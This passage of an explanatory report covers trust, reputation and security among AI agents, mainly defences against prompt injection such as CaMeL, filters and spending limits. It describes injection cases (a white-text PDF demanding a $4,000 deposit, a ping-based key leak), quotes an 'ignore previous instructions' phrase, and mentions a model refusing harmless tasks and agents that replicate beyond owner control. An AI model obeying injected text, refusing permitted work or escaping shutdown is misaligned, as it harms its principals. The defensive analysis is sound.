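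Competing standards could also leave agents unable to read each other's credentials. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) lists six other organisations and various industry groups working on AI standards. Flanagan nevertheless found less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect. Reid and colleagues are more worried, because vendors can implement even the same standard differently.

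### Judging strangers by their past

Long before language models, researchers looked for ways to estimate an agent's future behaviour from its past. The beta reputation system, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002, gives an agent with r good and s bad dealings a score of (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). A garage with eight good and two bad repairs scores 9/12, or 0.75, and one with no record scores 0.5.

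Such a score is reliable only if the garage keeps the same identity. A garage with one good repair and five bad ones scores 0.25, but it can raise its score to 0.5 by closing its account and returning under a new name. The system could give newcomers a lower starting score, but then honest newcomers would have to build up their scores because of other people's fraud. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick described this problem in their 2001 paper "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms."

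An agent in an open system often meets strangers, so it needs evidence beyond its own experience. In 2006 Trung Dong Huynh, Nicholas Jennings and Nigel Shadbolt published FIRE, a trust model for open multi-agent systems. It combines the agent's own experience, reports from others, rules about roles, and references that the other party supplies. For example, the insurer might have a rule that licensed garages usually deserve more trust than unlicensed ones. References are easy to obtain, but a garage will choose its most satisfied customers to provide them.

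### Thirty-six fake customers

Reports from others are useful only if they come from different parties. Suppose four honest customers each give a garage 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The garage then creates 36 fake customers, each of whom gives it 1.0. The average is

(4 × 0.2 + 36 × 1.0)/40 = 0.92.

This is a Sybil attack, and it turns a bad garage into an apparently excellent one. If the reputation system can trace all 36 to one principal and counts them once, the average falls to

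(4 × 0.2 + 1.0)/5 = 0.36.

That is still higher than any honest customer's rating. If the system can also identify the principal as the garage itself, it can discard the fake rating and return to 0.2.

Principal binding makes faking customers harder, but not impossible. The garage could still pay 36 real people for good reviews or take over the agents of 36 honest companies, and in both cases the system would find 36 different principals.

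In the 2002 paper that introduced the term "Sybil attack", John Douceur showed that a system cannot rule out such attacks under realistic conditions without a central authority to vouch for identities. Making all identities solve a difficult puzzle at the same moment limits how many one computer can support, but an attacker with 36 times the computing power of an ordinary participant could still support 36.

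### Trust that flows from known agents

A system can give more weight to ratings from agents that others trust. Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina used this idea in EigenTrust, their 2003 algorithm for file-sharing networks where anyone could offer fake files.

Each agent i first subtracts its bad dealings with agent j from its good ones and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides the result by its total for all agents, which gives cᵢⱼ, the share of i's trust that goes to j. The system calculates everyone's score by repeating

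t(k+1) = (1 − a)Cᵀt(k) + a·p.

The symbols have these meanings:

- t(k) is the list of all agents' trust scores after k rounds. The scores add up to 1.
- C is the table of all the shares cᵢⱼ, with one row for each agent that gives trust. Cᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying it by t(k) adds up the trust each agent receives, giving more weight to agents with higher scores.
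- p is a list of the shares of trust that the system's designers assign in advance to agents they know. These also add up to 1.
- a is a number between 0 and 1. It sets how much of each new score comes from p and how much from other agents' ratings.

The calculation can start with t(0) = p and continues until the scores stop changing.

Suppose the designers trust only a motoring club in advance, and a is 0.2. The club gives all its trust to one garage, and the garage gives all its trust to the club. A group of fake agents trust only each other. The table shows the final scores, and how they change if the garage gives one of the fakes a tenth of its trust after a good deal.

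| | Garage trusts only the club | Garage gives a tenth of its trust to a fake |
|---|---|---|
| Motoring club | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Garage | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| All fake agents together | 0.00 | 0.15 |

In the first case, the fakes receive no trust, however many there are. In the second, a small amount of trust enters the group in each round, and the fakes keep passing it among themselves until they hold 15% of the total. This share is the same whether the group has 3 members or 3,000, unless the extra members also win trust from honest agents.

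The result therefore depends heavily on p. Suppose the designers knew none of the agents and divided p equally among 4 honest agents and 36 fake ones. If neither group trusted the other, the fakes would end up with 90% of the trust. EigenTrust reduces the Sybil problem only if somebody can identify a few honest agents in advance. It also discards some useful information. Because it replaces negative numbers with zero, an agent that has repeatedly cheated the insurer gets the same share of the insurer's trust as one the insurer has never met.

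### Do language models praise too much?

Older reputation models usually combined numbers by fixed rules, but agents running on language models can also exchange opinions in prose. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* with 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. After each encounter, an agent could revise its opinion of its partner, gossip about it to others, and decide whether to deal with it again.

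In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, agents with this system cooperated 93% of the time by the end, compared with 9% without it. Removing only the gossip lowered the rate to 90%, so most of the benefit came from the agents' own experience. Results in two other games were similar. These results are less encouraging for the insurer, which may meet a towing firm only once, because the 20 agents met repeatedly and could learn about each other directly.

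In one of these games, agents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme. About 90% of the gossip was positive, but about 85% of the agents were taking part by the end, so there was a lot to praise. Ren and colleagues conclude that language models, unlike people, prefer to share praise, but the result could also reflect accurate reporting. A better test would give agents equal numbers of helpful and harmful partners and compare what they pass on about each group.

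Reid and colleagues nevertheless treat excessive praise as an established weakness and advise platforms to reward negative reports. This is reasonable because an agent that has lost money to a bad garage gains little by warning others. But rewarding complaints could encourage false ones, so the platform would need evidence for each complaint.

Agents may also dispute an opinion too rarely once someone has agreed with it. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) compares discussions of absent third parties on Moltbook and on PTT, a Taiwanese forum for humans. After a first agreeing reply, nobody challenged the opinion in 83.6% of the Moltbook threads, compared with 44.7% of the PTT threads. The Moltbook figure comes from only 55 threads, and humans may have written some of the posts. Still, a false accusation or a fake recommendation could go unchallenged in the same way, so a reputation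 system shouldn't treat a lack of objections as confirmation.

Even an accurate record of past behavior may not predict what an agent will do next. Reid and colleagues describe agents that build up trust and then cheat when they have the most to gain. A towing firm could complete fifty $100 jobs honestly, then ask for a $20,000 deposit and disappear. An honest agent can also start behaving differently if its owner replaces the model, even though its key and reputation stay the same.

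### Registries of agents

A registry could keep all this information in one place. It might list each agent's address and principal, publish which credentials have been withdrawn, and collect reports of past dealings. A2A has no standard registry, but several projects offer their own. According to Reid and colleagues, MIT's Project NANDA is building a federated registry, run by many institutions, with signals such as accuracy, timeliness and the number of incidents. Agents in the AI Village, the public experiment from the second section, have registered themselves on a2aregistry.org and Mycelnet.

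An agent that can register itself in such a directory could probably register under several names, so an entry helps others find the agent but is weak evidence of honesty. Project NANDA's reputation signals come from agents' reports about each other, which colluding agents could inflate. A good early score can also keep an agent ahead of better newcomers, because popular agents attract more customers and therefore more ratings. In August 2026 Reid and colleagues found no deployed reputation system that both resisted Sybil attacks and corrected for excessive praise.

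### Should agents have to identify themselves?

Privacy is the main objection to solving the problems of anonymous agents by making every agent identify its principal. For example, a driver might ask an agent to find out whether a policy covers accidents that happen after the driver takes a certain medicine. If the agent has to give the driver's name, the insurer can store the question and use it when the driver renews the policy. Agents may also visit many more sites than their users would, so records of those visits could reveal far more about a person than records of their browsing do today.

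Compulsory identification could also exclude people without official documents, small firms, and anyone whose self-hosted agent has no issuer. Schneier (2026) published an email in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* whose sender claimed to be an AI agent trying to earn money online. The sender complained that websites refused it whether or not it declared itself a bot. Its claims are unverified, and Schneier calls the emails "vaguely coherent", but blocking an honest agent because it identified itself does reward concealment.

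A third objection is that whoever issues credentials can refuse or withdraw them, and a large platform could use this power against competitors' agents. Criminals may steal credentials or pretend to be human, so honest users could bear most of the burden of a universal rule.

Supporters of identification can answer much of this with selective disclosure, which lets an agent prove one fact without revealing the rest. In one common method, the issuer of a credential signs a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each fact in it. The agent reveals only the facts the other side needs, and the other side checks them against the signed hashes. A zero-knowledge proof, a more advanced method, can show that a customer has sufficient funds without revealing the account balance. Some services may need no identity at all if the agent pays for what it uses. *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What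 They Access* (Manic, 2026) reports that Cloudflare announced wallets for agents in August, with identity optional.

Even with selective disclosure, privacy conflicts with protection from Sybil attacks. To count 36 fake customers as one, a reputation system must be able to link them, and the same ability could let it track an honest person. One compromise is to give each principal a single pseudonym per site. The garage could then rate itself only once on a given site, but two sites could not match their records by comparing pseudonyms. Somebody still has to check that each person or company gets only one pseudonym per site. Reid and colleagues note that such checks usually rely on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, which again risks excluding anyone who lacks them.

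Several competing issuers would reduce each one's power, but a careless issuer could then let fake identities into the whole system. The insurer would have to decide which issuers to accept, much as EigenTrust's designers have to choose p.

The insurer can avoid much of this conflict by asking for identification only when it needs to know who is involved. An agent could ask general questions about a policy anonymously. To file a claim, it would have to prove that it acts for a policyholder. To receive a payment, it would also have to name a person or company the insurer could hold responsible if the claim turned out to be false.

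## How can a deployer limit the harm an untrusted counterparty can do?

Even a parts supplier with valid credentials may send the insurer a harmful message, and the insurer's agent may act on it. A careful deployer plans for both failures happening at once and limits the damage they can do together.

The strictest designs can keep a stranger's text from determining what an agent does. But they can't verify the stranger's claims, and they leave many tasks unfinished. Deployers therefore also use looser filters, human approval and hard limits on spending.

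### Why assume that the model will be fooled?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents by hiding instructions in emails, code and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

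These models date from 2025, and most ran without extended reasoning. The attackers could also read the agent's conversation beforehand, which a real supplier usually can't. But successes kept rising in step with the number of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% success rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that deployers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program, and enforce rules in software outside the model. Training a model to rank its instructions still helps, but security shouldn't depend on it alone. Reid and colleagues recommend that deployers in open environments likewise assume any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first.

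### A narrow agent or a general one?

Reid and colleagues derive two opposite kinds of agent from this premise. One is a narrow agent, which follows a set procedure, answers from approved documents and has few tools. It suits claims forms and customer questions, where the work is simple but the wording varies. For example, Buddy helps customers of the Australian hardware chain Bunnings choose products. The deployer also has to consider what its agents can do together, since one that reads customer files and another that sends emails could together leak a file.

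A general agent can look for new suppliers, negotiate and handle surprises. It has to treat every outsider as untrusted, including the remote tools it calls. Its deployer decides in advance which counterparties it may deal with, how much may be at stake, what checks counterparties must pass and when the agent should withdraw. A narrow agent is easier to control because it avoids much of the danger. A general agent needs most of the protections below, and each one removes some of its freedom.

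### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, a program has only the permissions that its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this at five levels. For an agent that buys parts for the insurer, they might look like this:

- **Tools:** it has no tool for changing bank details.
- **Steps:** it can use the payment tool only once it has a quote.
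- **Inputs:** it can pay only registered suppliers, and only small amounts.
- **Data:** it sees the part number but not the customer's file.
- **Delegation:** any agent it starts has only the authority that the subtask needs.

If software outside the model enforces these limits, the agent can't use a tool it doesn't have, whatever instructions a message contains. The agent is also less likely to misuse its remaining tools, but it still can. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent allowed to send emails can leak private data in an email that looks ordinary.

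Lists of permissions also tend to have gaps. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running "ping", which checks whether another computer is reachable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a hidden instruction used ping to leak secret keys. The attacker had put the secret in the address to be contacted, and ping leaked it by looking up that address before making contact.

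*The Same Zero* (2026) measured how much such restrictions reduce an agent's ability to complete the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attacks in the data an agent's tools return. An undefended agent running on a DeepSeek model completed 86.6% of the tasks, and 4.3% of the attacks on it succeeded. A filter that removed tools the task did not seem to need stopped all 576 attacks, but the agent then completed only 25.0% of the tasks.

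A set of rules that checked each action did much better, with 79.7% of tasks completed and 0.5% of attacks successful. All three successful attacks changed the user's password. The rules also checked for a "recipient" field but not for the "recipients", "cc" and "bcc" fields that AgentDojo's email tool uses.

### Fixed formats and a reader without tools

If a supplier has to fill in a form with a part number, a price and a delivery date, it has nowhere to write an instruction. An ordinary program can check that the price is a number and that the part is in the catalogue. This guarantees that only permitted kinds of values reach the agent, as long as the form has no free-text field. How much this limits the deployer's choice of suppliers depends on how many can't or won't use the form, which the benchmarks don't measure.

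Many suppliers will send a PDF or an email instead, so a model has to read it. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models, a planner and a reader. The planner decides which tools to use based on the principal's request, and never sees the supplier's text. The reader processes that text and returns only the data that the plan asks for. It has no tools, so it can't make a payment even if a hidden instruction in the text fools it.

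The supplier's text therefore can't add actions to the plan, but it can still corrupt the data those actions use. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that separating the models may not prevent this. The model that reads the text could be tricked into returning the attacker's account number to a planner that has correctly decided to make a payment.

### Labelling data by its origin

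Taint tracking deals with corrupted data by labelling each value with its origin and carrying the label through every step. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines taint tracking with Willison's two models:

1. The planner turns the principal's request into a short program without seeing any outside text.
2. Separate software, called the interpreter, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
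3. When the program needs a fact from a message, the interpreter asks the reader and stores the answer as a value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a rule written in ordinary code examines the action, its inputs and their labels, then allows or refuses it.

A deployer could block any payment to an account number that came from a supplier's message. This rule doesn't depend on detecting an attack, so rewording an instruction hidden in the message doesn't help the attacker.

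Ko and colleagues warn that a language model doesn't preserve the labels on its input, so CaMeL's interpreter labels whatever the reader returns. Another company's software may not keep the labels either, so the insurer should treat everything that arrives from outside as untrusted, even data it originally sent.

A supplier can still influence which steps the program runs. If the program buys the part when the price is under $50 and otherwise asks an employee, the supplier controls that choice through its price. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) also discusses a weakness that Garby and colleagues found in the interpreter. Suppose a program starts with "approval needed: no" and changes it to "yes" only if the quote mentions a deposit. If the quote doesn't mention one, the "no" keeps its trusted label even though it depended on the supplier's text. The guarantee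 therefore holds for the design but not for every version of the software.

Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before any of it runs. The check can reject a plan that makes a payment before getting approval, without first spending money on model calls. It may also block some safe plans, because it has to account for every way a loop could run.

Sources disagree about how well agents complete ordinary tasks under CaMeL. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks while keeping comparable task performance, but later tests were much less favourable. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw and Progent, two less rigid defences, each completed 59. In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL completed about 40% of ordinary tasks, compared with 87% for an undefended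 agent. Both papers present rival systems, so their researchers had little reason to optimise CaMeL's performance.

### When one protected agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately isn't enough if the agents give each other instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2. A user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the details to an outside address as well.

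The database agent and the coordinating agent both followed their plans. But the coordinator pasted the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to a third agent, which sent messages. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the details to the attacker.

Multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel, and the receiving planner can't read the data channel. In tests of five models on an office benchmark adapted from AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

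The attacks in this benchmark were fixed texts, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without protection. The test therefore can't show how much CaMeL would help GPT-5.5 against people who adapt their attacks. The main argument for using CaMeL with a strong model is its design, which doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that each system completed, with no attack. The first benchmark covers the maintenance of industrial equipment.

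| Model | Maintenance, no CaMeL | Maintenance, multi-CaMeL | Office, no CaMeL | Office, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 26.8% |

Claude's office scores are low partly because it often refused harmless tasks. The newer models' scores generally fell less than the older models' did, and most of their drop came from CaMeL itself rather than the separate channels. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's original designers, call the drop modest for the strongest models. This seems generous, because GPT-5.5 failed 34% of the office tasks with multi-CaMeL and 13% without it.

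Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. In some maintenance tasks, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested dates returned data for other dates, and the program continued normally. A purchasing agent could similarly order a mirror for the wrong side of a car.

Multi-CaMeL also assumes that every agent takes instructions from only one other agent, so it doesn't yet cover agents that talk as equals. The insurer can use it among its own agents, but a supplier's agent should never have access to the instruction channel.

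### Filters between a personal agent and outside agents

A fixed plan works poorly in a negotiation, where each reply may call for a new decision. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* lets the assistant keep planning but restricts what it can read. In one filter, a language model converts incoming messages into a predefined set of fields, such as room type and price per night, and an ordinary program then deletes every field or value that isn't on the permitted list. The filter also replaces names with labels, so a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" would reach the assistant as "hotel_3".

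The other filter makes the user's data less specific before it reaches the assistant, for example by replacing a home address with a region or an exact age with "adult". This filter never receives the outside agent's messages, so they can't cause it to reveal more. A language model writes the rules for both filters in advance from sample conversations.

The researchers tested the filters on ConVerse, the benchmark described earlier in which assistants deal with outside agents. In travel planning with GPT-5, the success rate of privacy attacks fell from 88.5% to 7.8%, and that of security attacks fell from 55.3% to 3.3%. GPT-5 still completed 95.6% of the plan during the privacy tests, down from 96.6% without the filters. Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate fell by about four percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed more of the plan, perhaps because they had less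 irrelevant text to process.

The filters guarantee that an outside agent's free text doesn't reach the assistant, but they only make leaks less likely, because the rules may allow too much detail. Across travel, insurance and real estate, 16.8% of privacy attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 still succeeded. In about three-quarters of the remaining security failures, the outside agent got the assistant to accept a valid product that the user didn't need, mostly in insurance. The filters may also have greater drawbacks in open-ended work such as programming, where it is hard to list every permitted value.

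### When a person has to approve

The insurer can require an employee's approval for actions it can't undo, such as a large payment or an email containing customer data. If the payment software blocks unapproved payments, the agent can't skip this step. But the employee may approve an action without understanding it.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists several ways human approval can fail. An approval screen may say "update customer record" when the action changes a live database. Five agents working on one job may produce five separate requests, none of which shows the whole job. Some systems treat an unanswered request as approved, so an attacker could send one on Friday evening and let it time out before Monday. The researchers identified these plausible threats with the help of AI and did not measure how often they occur.

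The employee should see the amount, the payee and the supplier's original message instead of relying on the agent's summary. That summary may not reveal an attack, since most of the successful attacks in the competition also had to keep the agent's final reply free of any sign of the attack. If nobody answers in time, the system should refuse the action.

Nobody seems to have measured how many tasks go unfinished because agents must wait for approval. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence. Agents in this benchmark often stopped to ask for confirmation, which lowered their scores so much that the researchers told them to continue without asking. A company can avoid some of these unfinished tasks by having someone available to answer, but it must pay for that person's time.

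### One quote, from arrival to payment

Suppose a customer needs new glass for a wing mirror, and the insurer's agent asks a supplier that registered last month for a quote. The supplier replies with a PDF quoting $38. The PDF also contains a message in white text on the white background, which says the supplier's bank account has changed and instructs the agent to pay a $4,000 deposit into the new account and attach the customer's claim file.

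The planner wrote its program before the PDF arrived and never reads the PDF. The program extracts the part number, price and delivery date, pays if the part is correct and costs no more than $50, and otherwise sends the quote to an employee. No step in the program opens the claim file, and the agent doesn't have permission to open it.

The reader opens the PDF and may be fooled by it, but it has no tools, so the worst it can do is return wrong values. An ordinary program then checks those values. The program has no field for a new bank account or a request for documents, so it can't pass those two instructions on. But if the reader wrongly returned $4,000 as the price, the program would accept it because it is a valid number.

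The interpreter labels the price as coming from the supplier. Because $4,000 is above $50, the program sends the quote to an employee, who sees the original PDF next to the amount. Even if a mistake made the program try to pay at once, the payment rule would block any payment above $50 whose amount came from the supplier. The rule also takes the account number only from the insurer's verified records, so the money would not go to the attacker's account.

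### A false price in a valid format

Suppose the supplier hides nothing and quotes $49 for glass that other suppliers sell for $18. The price is a number, the part is correct, the account is the verified one and the amount is below the limit, so every check passes and the insurer pays $31 too much. The supplier could also take the money and never send the part.

A stricter rule could prevent this, such as the one in *CaMeLoT* that bars a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. But quoted prices come from suppliers, who are untrusted, so under this rule the agent could never pay one on its own. The insurer relaxes the rule for small amounts to make the agent useful, but this also allows small overcharges.

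The label shows where a price came from, not whether it is fair. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* acknowledges this gap and compares it to ordinary fraud, which markets handle through verification, legal liability and reputation. Filtering may even make a false offer harder to spot, because it removes pushy language that could have made the assistant suspicious. The insurer can compare the quote with prices from sources the supplier doesn't control, and pay only once the part arrives.

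### How much can the insurer lose?

The insurer can limit the loss from fraud that it fails to recognise. Suppose its payment software allows at most $50 per payment and 20 payments an hour, and the insurer takes up to 3 hours to notice a problem and stop all payments. The largest possible loss is

$50 × 20 × 3 = $3,000.

This figure assumes that every payment is fraudulent and that the model obeys every attack, so a cleverer attack can't raise it. But it depends on how the insurer sets up and counts the limits.

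| Set-up | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| One limit for all agents, counted over any 60 minutes | $3,000 |
| The count restarts on the hour | $4,000 |
| Ten agents, each with its own limit | $30,000 |
| The insurer stops payments within 1 hour | $1,000 |
| An added cap of $1,000 in any 24 hours | $1,000 |

The second row is higher because a three-hour period can overlap four clock hours. If an attack starts at 10:59, the agent can make 20 payments before 11:00, 20 in each of the next two hours, and 20 between 13:00 and 13:59.

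The software that enforces the limits has to be outside the agent's control, or a hidden instruction could get the agent to raise them. The insurer also has to be able to withdraw the agent's permission to pay, including for payments already queued. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on agent security and related engineering and found that research was much further along on attacks than on controls of this kind.

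The $3,000 covers only direct payments. A single email could leak a thousand customers' medical details, so the insurer needs separate limits on how many records an agent can read and where it can send them. Reid and colleagues recommend similar "circuit breakers" for the number of actions and tool calls, but note that the thresholds are hard to choose. Thresholds that are too low will interrupt normal work on a busy day, while ones that are too high will let a patient fraudster overcharge by a few dollars at a time without reaching them.

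### Do these limits defeat the purpose of a general agent?

People use general agents partly because they can't plan every step themselves. An online shop may require a buyer to log in or choose a delivery slot before ordering, and a useful agent has to follow such instructions. If a defence makes the agent ignore all outside instructions, the agent will also ignore the helpful ones.

The strongest evidence for this objection comes from Li and colleagues. All 60 tasks in their benchmark require the agent to change its plan midway and include at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Spotlighting marks untrusted text for the model, and PIGuard is a detector for hidden instructions. Progent updates the agent's permissions as it works, and DRIFT makes a plan but can approve changes to it.

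| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Spotlighting | 58.3% | 16.9% |
| PIGuard | 11.7% | 1.8% |
| Tool filter | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 36.7% | 1.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the three other models in the main comparison, so its perfect record against attacks means little here. The study used these older models because newer ones have probably been trained on the attack it tested. It reports that the defences also struggled with newer models, including GPT-5.1.

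The benchmark contains only the kind of task that CaMeL's fixed plan handles worst, while just 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan. Ordinary business work probably falls in between, and much of it, such as buying a known part from a registered supplier, follows the same steps every time. The instruction to continue without confirmation also kept the agent from asking the user, but a company could allow this when a plan no longer fits.

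Other results suggest that less rigid designs can be both safe and useful. The ConVerse filters barely reduced the number of completed travel plans. In its own tests, *Kairos* completed about 85% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 87% for the undefended agent, and 1.3% of attacks succeeded. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and Dziemian and colleagues point out that adaptive attackers have easily beaten defences that had reported attack success rates of zero. A low attack success rate on a fixed test is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than a design that keeps the stranger's text from reaching the planner.

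The insurer can use different designs for different parts of a job. An agent with no access to money or customer files can search the web, follow a shop's instructions and change its plan as often as needed. It then passes what it found, as untrusted data, to a purchasing agent with a fixed plan and a $50 limit. This keeps much of the flexibility in searching, but an employee still has to step in when a shop asks for something unexpected at payment.

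## Who is responsible when no single organisation controls the interaction?

The limits in the previous section cap what the insurer's own agent can spend, but they don't bind a supplier whose agent helps cause a mistake.

As of December 2026, a company usually has to honour the deals its agent makes, and firms that know each other can settle much of the remaining responsibility by contract. Parties that don't know each other rely mostly on voluntary standards. Nobody has the authority to stop a failure that spreads across the whole network.

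### Forty windscreens that nobody meant to buy

After a hailstorm, an insurer tells its agent to find windscreens. The agent may reserve stock without approval, but an employee has to approve any purchase above $1,000. In the insurer's software, "place order" means reserving goods until an employee confirms, but in a supplier's software it means making a binding purchase. The insurer's agent asks to place an order for 40 windscreens at $300 each. The supplier's agent accepts, sets the stock aside and hires a courier. The next morning the insurer receives an invoice for $12,000.

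Both agents followed their instructions, and both logs show a successful transaction. The insurer's payment limit keeps the money in its account but doesn't cancel the debt. Reid and colleagues give "place order" as an example of a term that firms should define jointly before their agents deal with each other.

An arbitrator would need evidence from both firms to decide who was at fault.

| Evidence | Who has it | What it would help to settle |
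|---|---|---|
| The message as sent and as received | Both firms | Whether it changed on the way |
| Each firm's definition of "place order" | Each firm, or the marketplace | Whether either firm should have known what the other meant |
| The agent's instructions and spending authority that day | The insurer | Whether the agent went beyond them |
| The supplier's confirmation | Both firms | Whether the insurer had a chance to object |
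| Earlier orders | Both firms | Which meaning they had used before |
| When each firm noticed, and what the supplier had spent by then | Each firm | How much of the loss they could have avoided |

The English case *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864) involved such a misunderstanding. A buyer had agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships had that name, and the buyer meant the one that sailed in October while the seller meant the one that sailed in December. The court found for the buyer. Under the usual American rule today, there is no contract if neither side had reason to know what the other meant. If only one side had reason to know, the other side's meaning prevails. The insurer would therefore be in a weak position if the supplier had published its definition and nobody at the insurer had read it.

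### Joining two sets of records

Each firm records only what happens within its own systems, so an investigator may be unable to match one firm's records to another's. Reid and colleagues propose a shared audit system with a common way of identifying agents and their principals, a log that reveals tampering, and each firm's signature on the record of its own agent's actions.

In one common design for such a log, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. Changing an old entry would change every later fingerprint. If the insurer and the supplier exchange their latest fingerprints during the deal, neither can later change its earlier entries undetected. They need to show each other the entries only if a dispute arises.

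A signature commits a firm to its account of events but doesn't prove that the account is true, since the supplier could record something false from the start. The insurer's copy of the messages would expose a lie about what the two agents wrote, but not one about the instructions the supplier gave its agent. Even perfect records may not identify a culprit, because the windscreen order could have gone wrong without anyone breaking a rule. The firms then need a rule for sharing the loss.

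### What one firm can't reverse or stop

The insurer can roll back its own database, but the supplier may already have shipped the glass or hired subcontractors. Cancelling the deal requires the supplier's agreement, a right in the contract or a court order, all of which take much longer than the seconds the agents took to make it.

Data is even harder to take back. If the insurer's agent sends the supplier a list of customers' addresses, the supplier can promise to delete it, but the insurer can't check that every copy is gone. The supplier may also not know what the customers consented to. Reid and colleagues suggest letting the agent work only with placeholders. Separate software then inserts only the real values that the recipient is allowed to have.

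Some failures involve far more than two firms. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, one insurer cuts its price slightly and thousands of customers' agents switch to it at once. It raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest insurer, which then raises its price too. Stock exchanges deal with comparable problems by suspending trading. Trading algorithms appear to have contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which US shares temporarily lost about $1 trillion in value.

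An exchange can suspend trading because everyone trades through it, but an open network of agents has no such central point. Marketplaces can pause their own transactions, registries can withdraw a poisoned tool, and computer emergency teams coordinate responses to ordinary cyberattacks. According to Reid and colleagues, no standards body has brought the operators together to combine these powers across platforms. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted a network. Halting it on a false alarm could interrupt the business of thousands of honest firms, so an operator that fears being sued may wait too long.

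Stopping the original agent may not be enough either. Reid and colleagues discuss agents that copy themselves, obtain computing power and keep running after their owner believes they have stopped. The owner can cap spending and the number of copies in advance, but once copies are running on other people's machines, no single party can shut them all down.

### Rules that every firm accepts

In federated governance, firms give up some freedom in return for rules that bind the others too. The rules have two parts: an agreement between the firms, and shared software that enforces some of it. The garage marketplace from the first section could have prevented the windscreen dispute at several points:

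- To join, each firm links its agents to an accountable company and accepts standards of conduct.
- The operator defines "reserve" and "place order" and rejects messages that use other terms.
- Before a deal becomes binding, both agents restate it in a fixed form, such as "binding purchase, 40 windscreens, $12,000". The insurer's software recognises a purchase above $1,000 and alerts an employee.
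- Either firm can cancel within a set period.
- If they still disagree, a named arbitrator decides, using kinds of evidence that both firms accepted when they joined.

The arbitrator is necessary because each firm can honestly claim that its agent acted correctly. Without someone who has the authority to interpret the agreement, the dispute stays unresolved.

A cancellation period delays delivery, because the supplier can't safely ship until the period ends. Suppose one order in 500 is wrong and each wrong order costs $12,000. A period that catches every mistake would save an average of $24 per order. If a day's delay costs the insurer $40 per order in hire cars, the period costs more than it saves. The marketplace could apply it only to unusually large orders, or to parts that nobody needs that day.

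Members of a marketplace also have to agree in advance on how to respond to incidents. If a supplier's agent leaks customers' details, the plan should name who suspends the agent, who preserves the logs and who informs the customers. Firms have a reason to keep quiet about their failures. Reid and colleagues note that public collections such as the AI Incident Database mostly record harms that are already public, so they miss the subtler failures that companies discover internally. A marketplace can make reporting to other members a condition of entry, which could warn them before they make the same mistake.

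These rules protect members better than they protect outsiders. If garages' agents collude on prices, drivers pay more, though they never signed the agreement. The operator may also have interests of its own. Reid and colleagues treat a platform that runs its own agents as just another participant. This seems too generous, because the platform would write the rules and might judge disputes in which it has a stake.

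### Voluntary standards without a central authority

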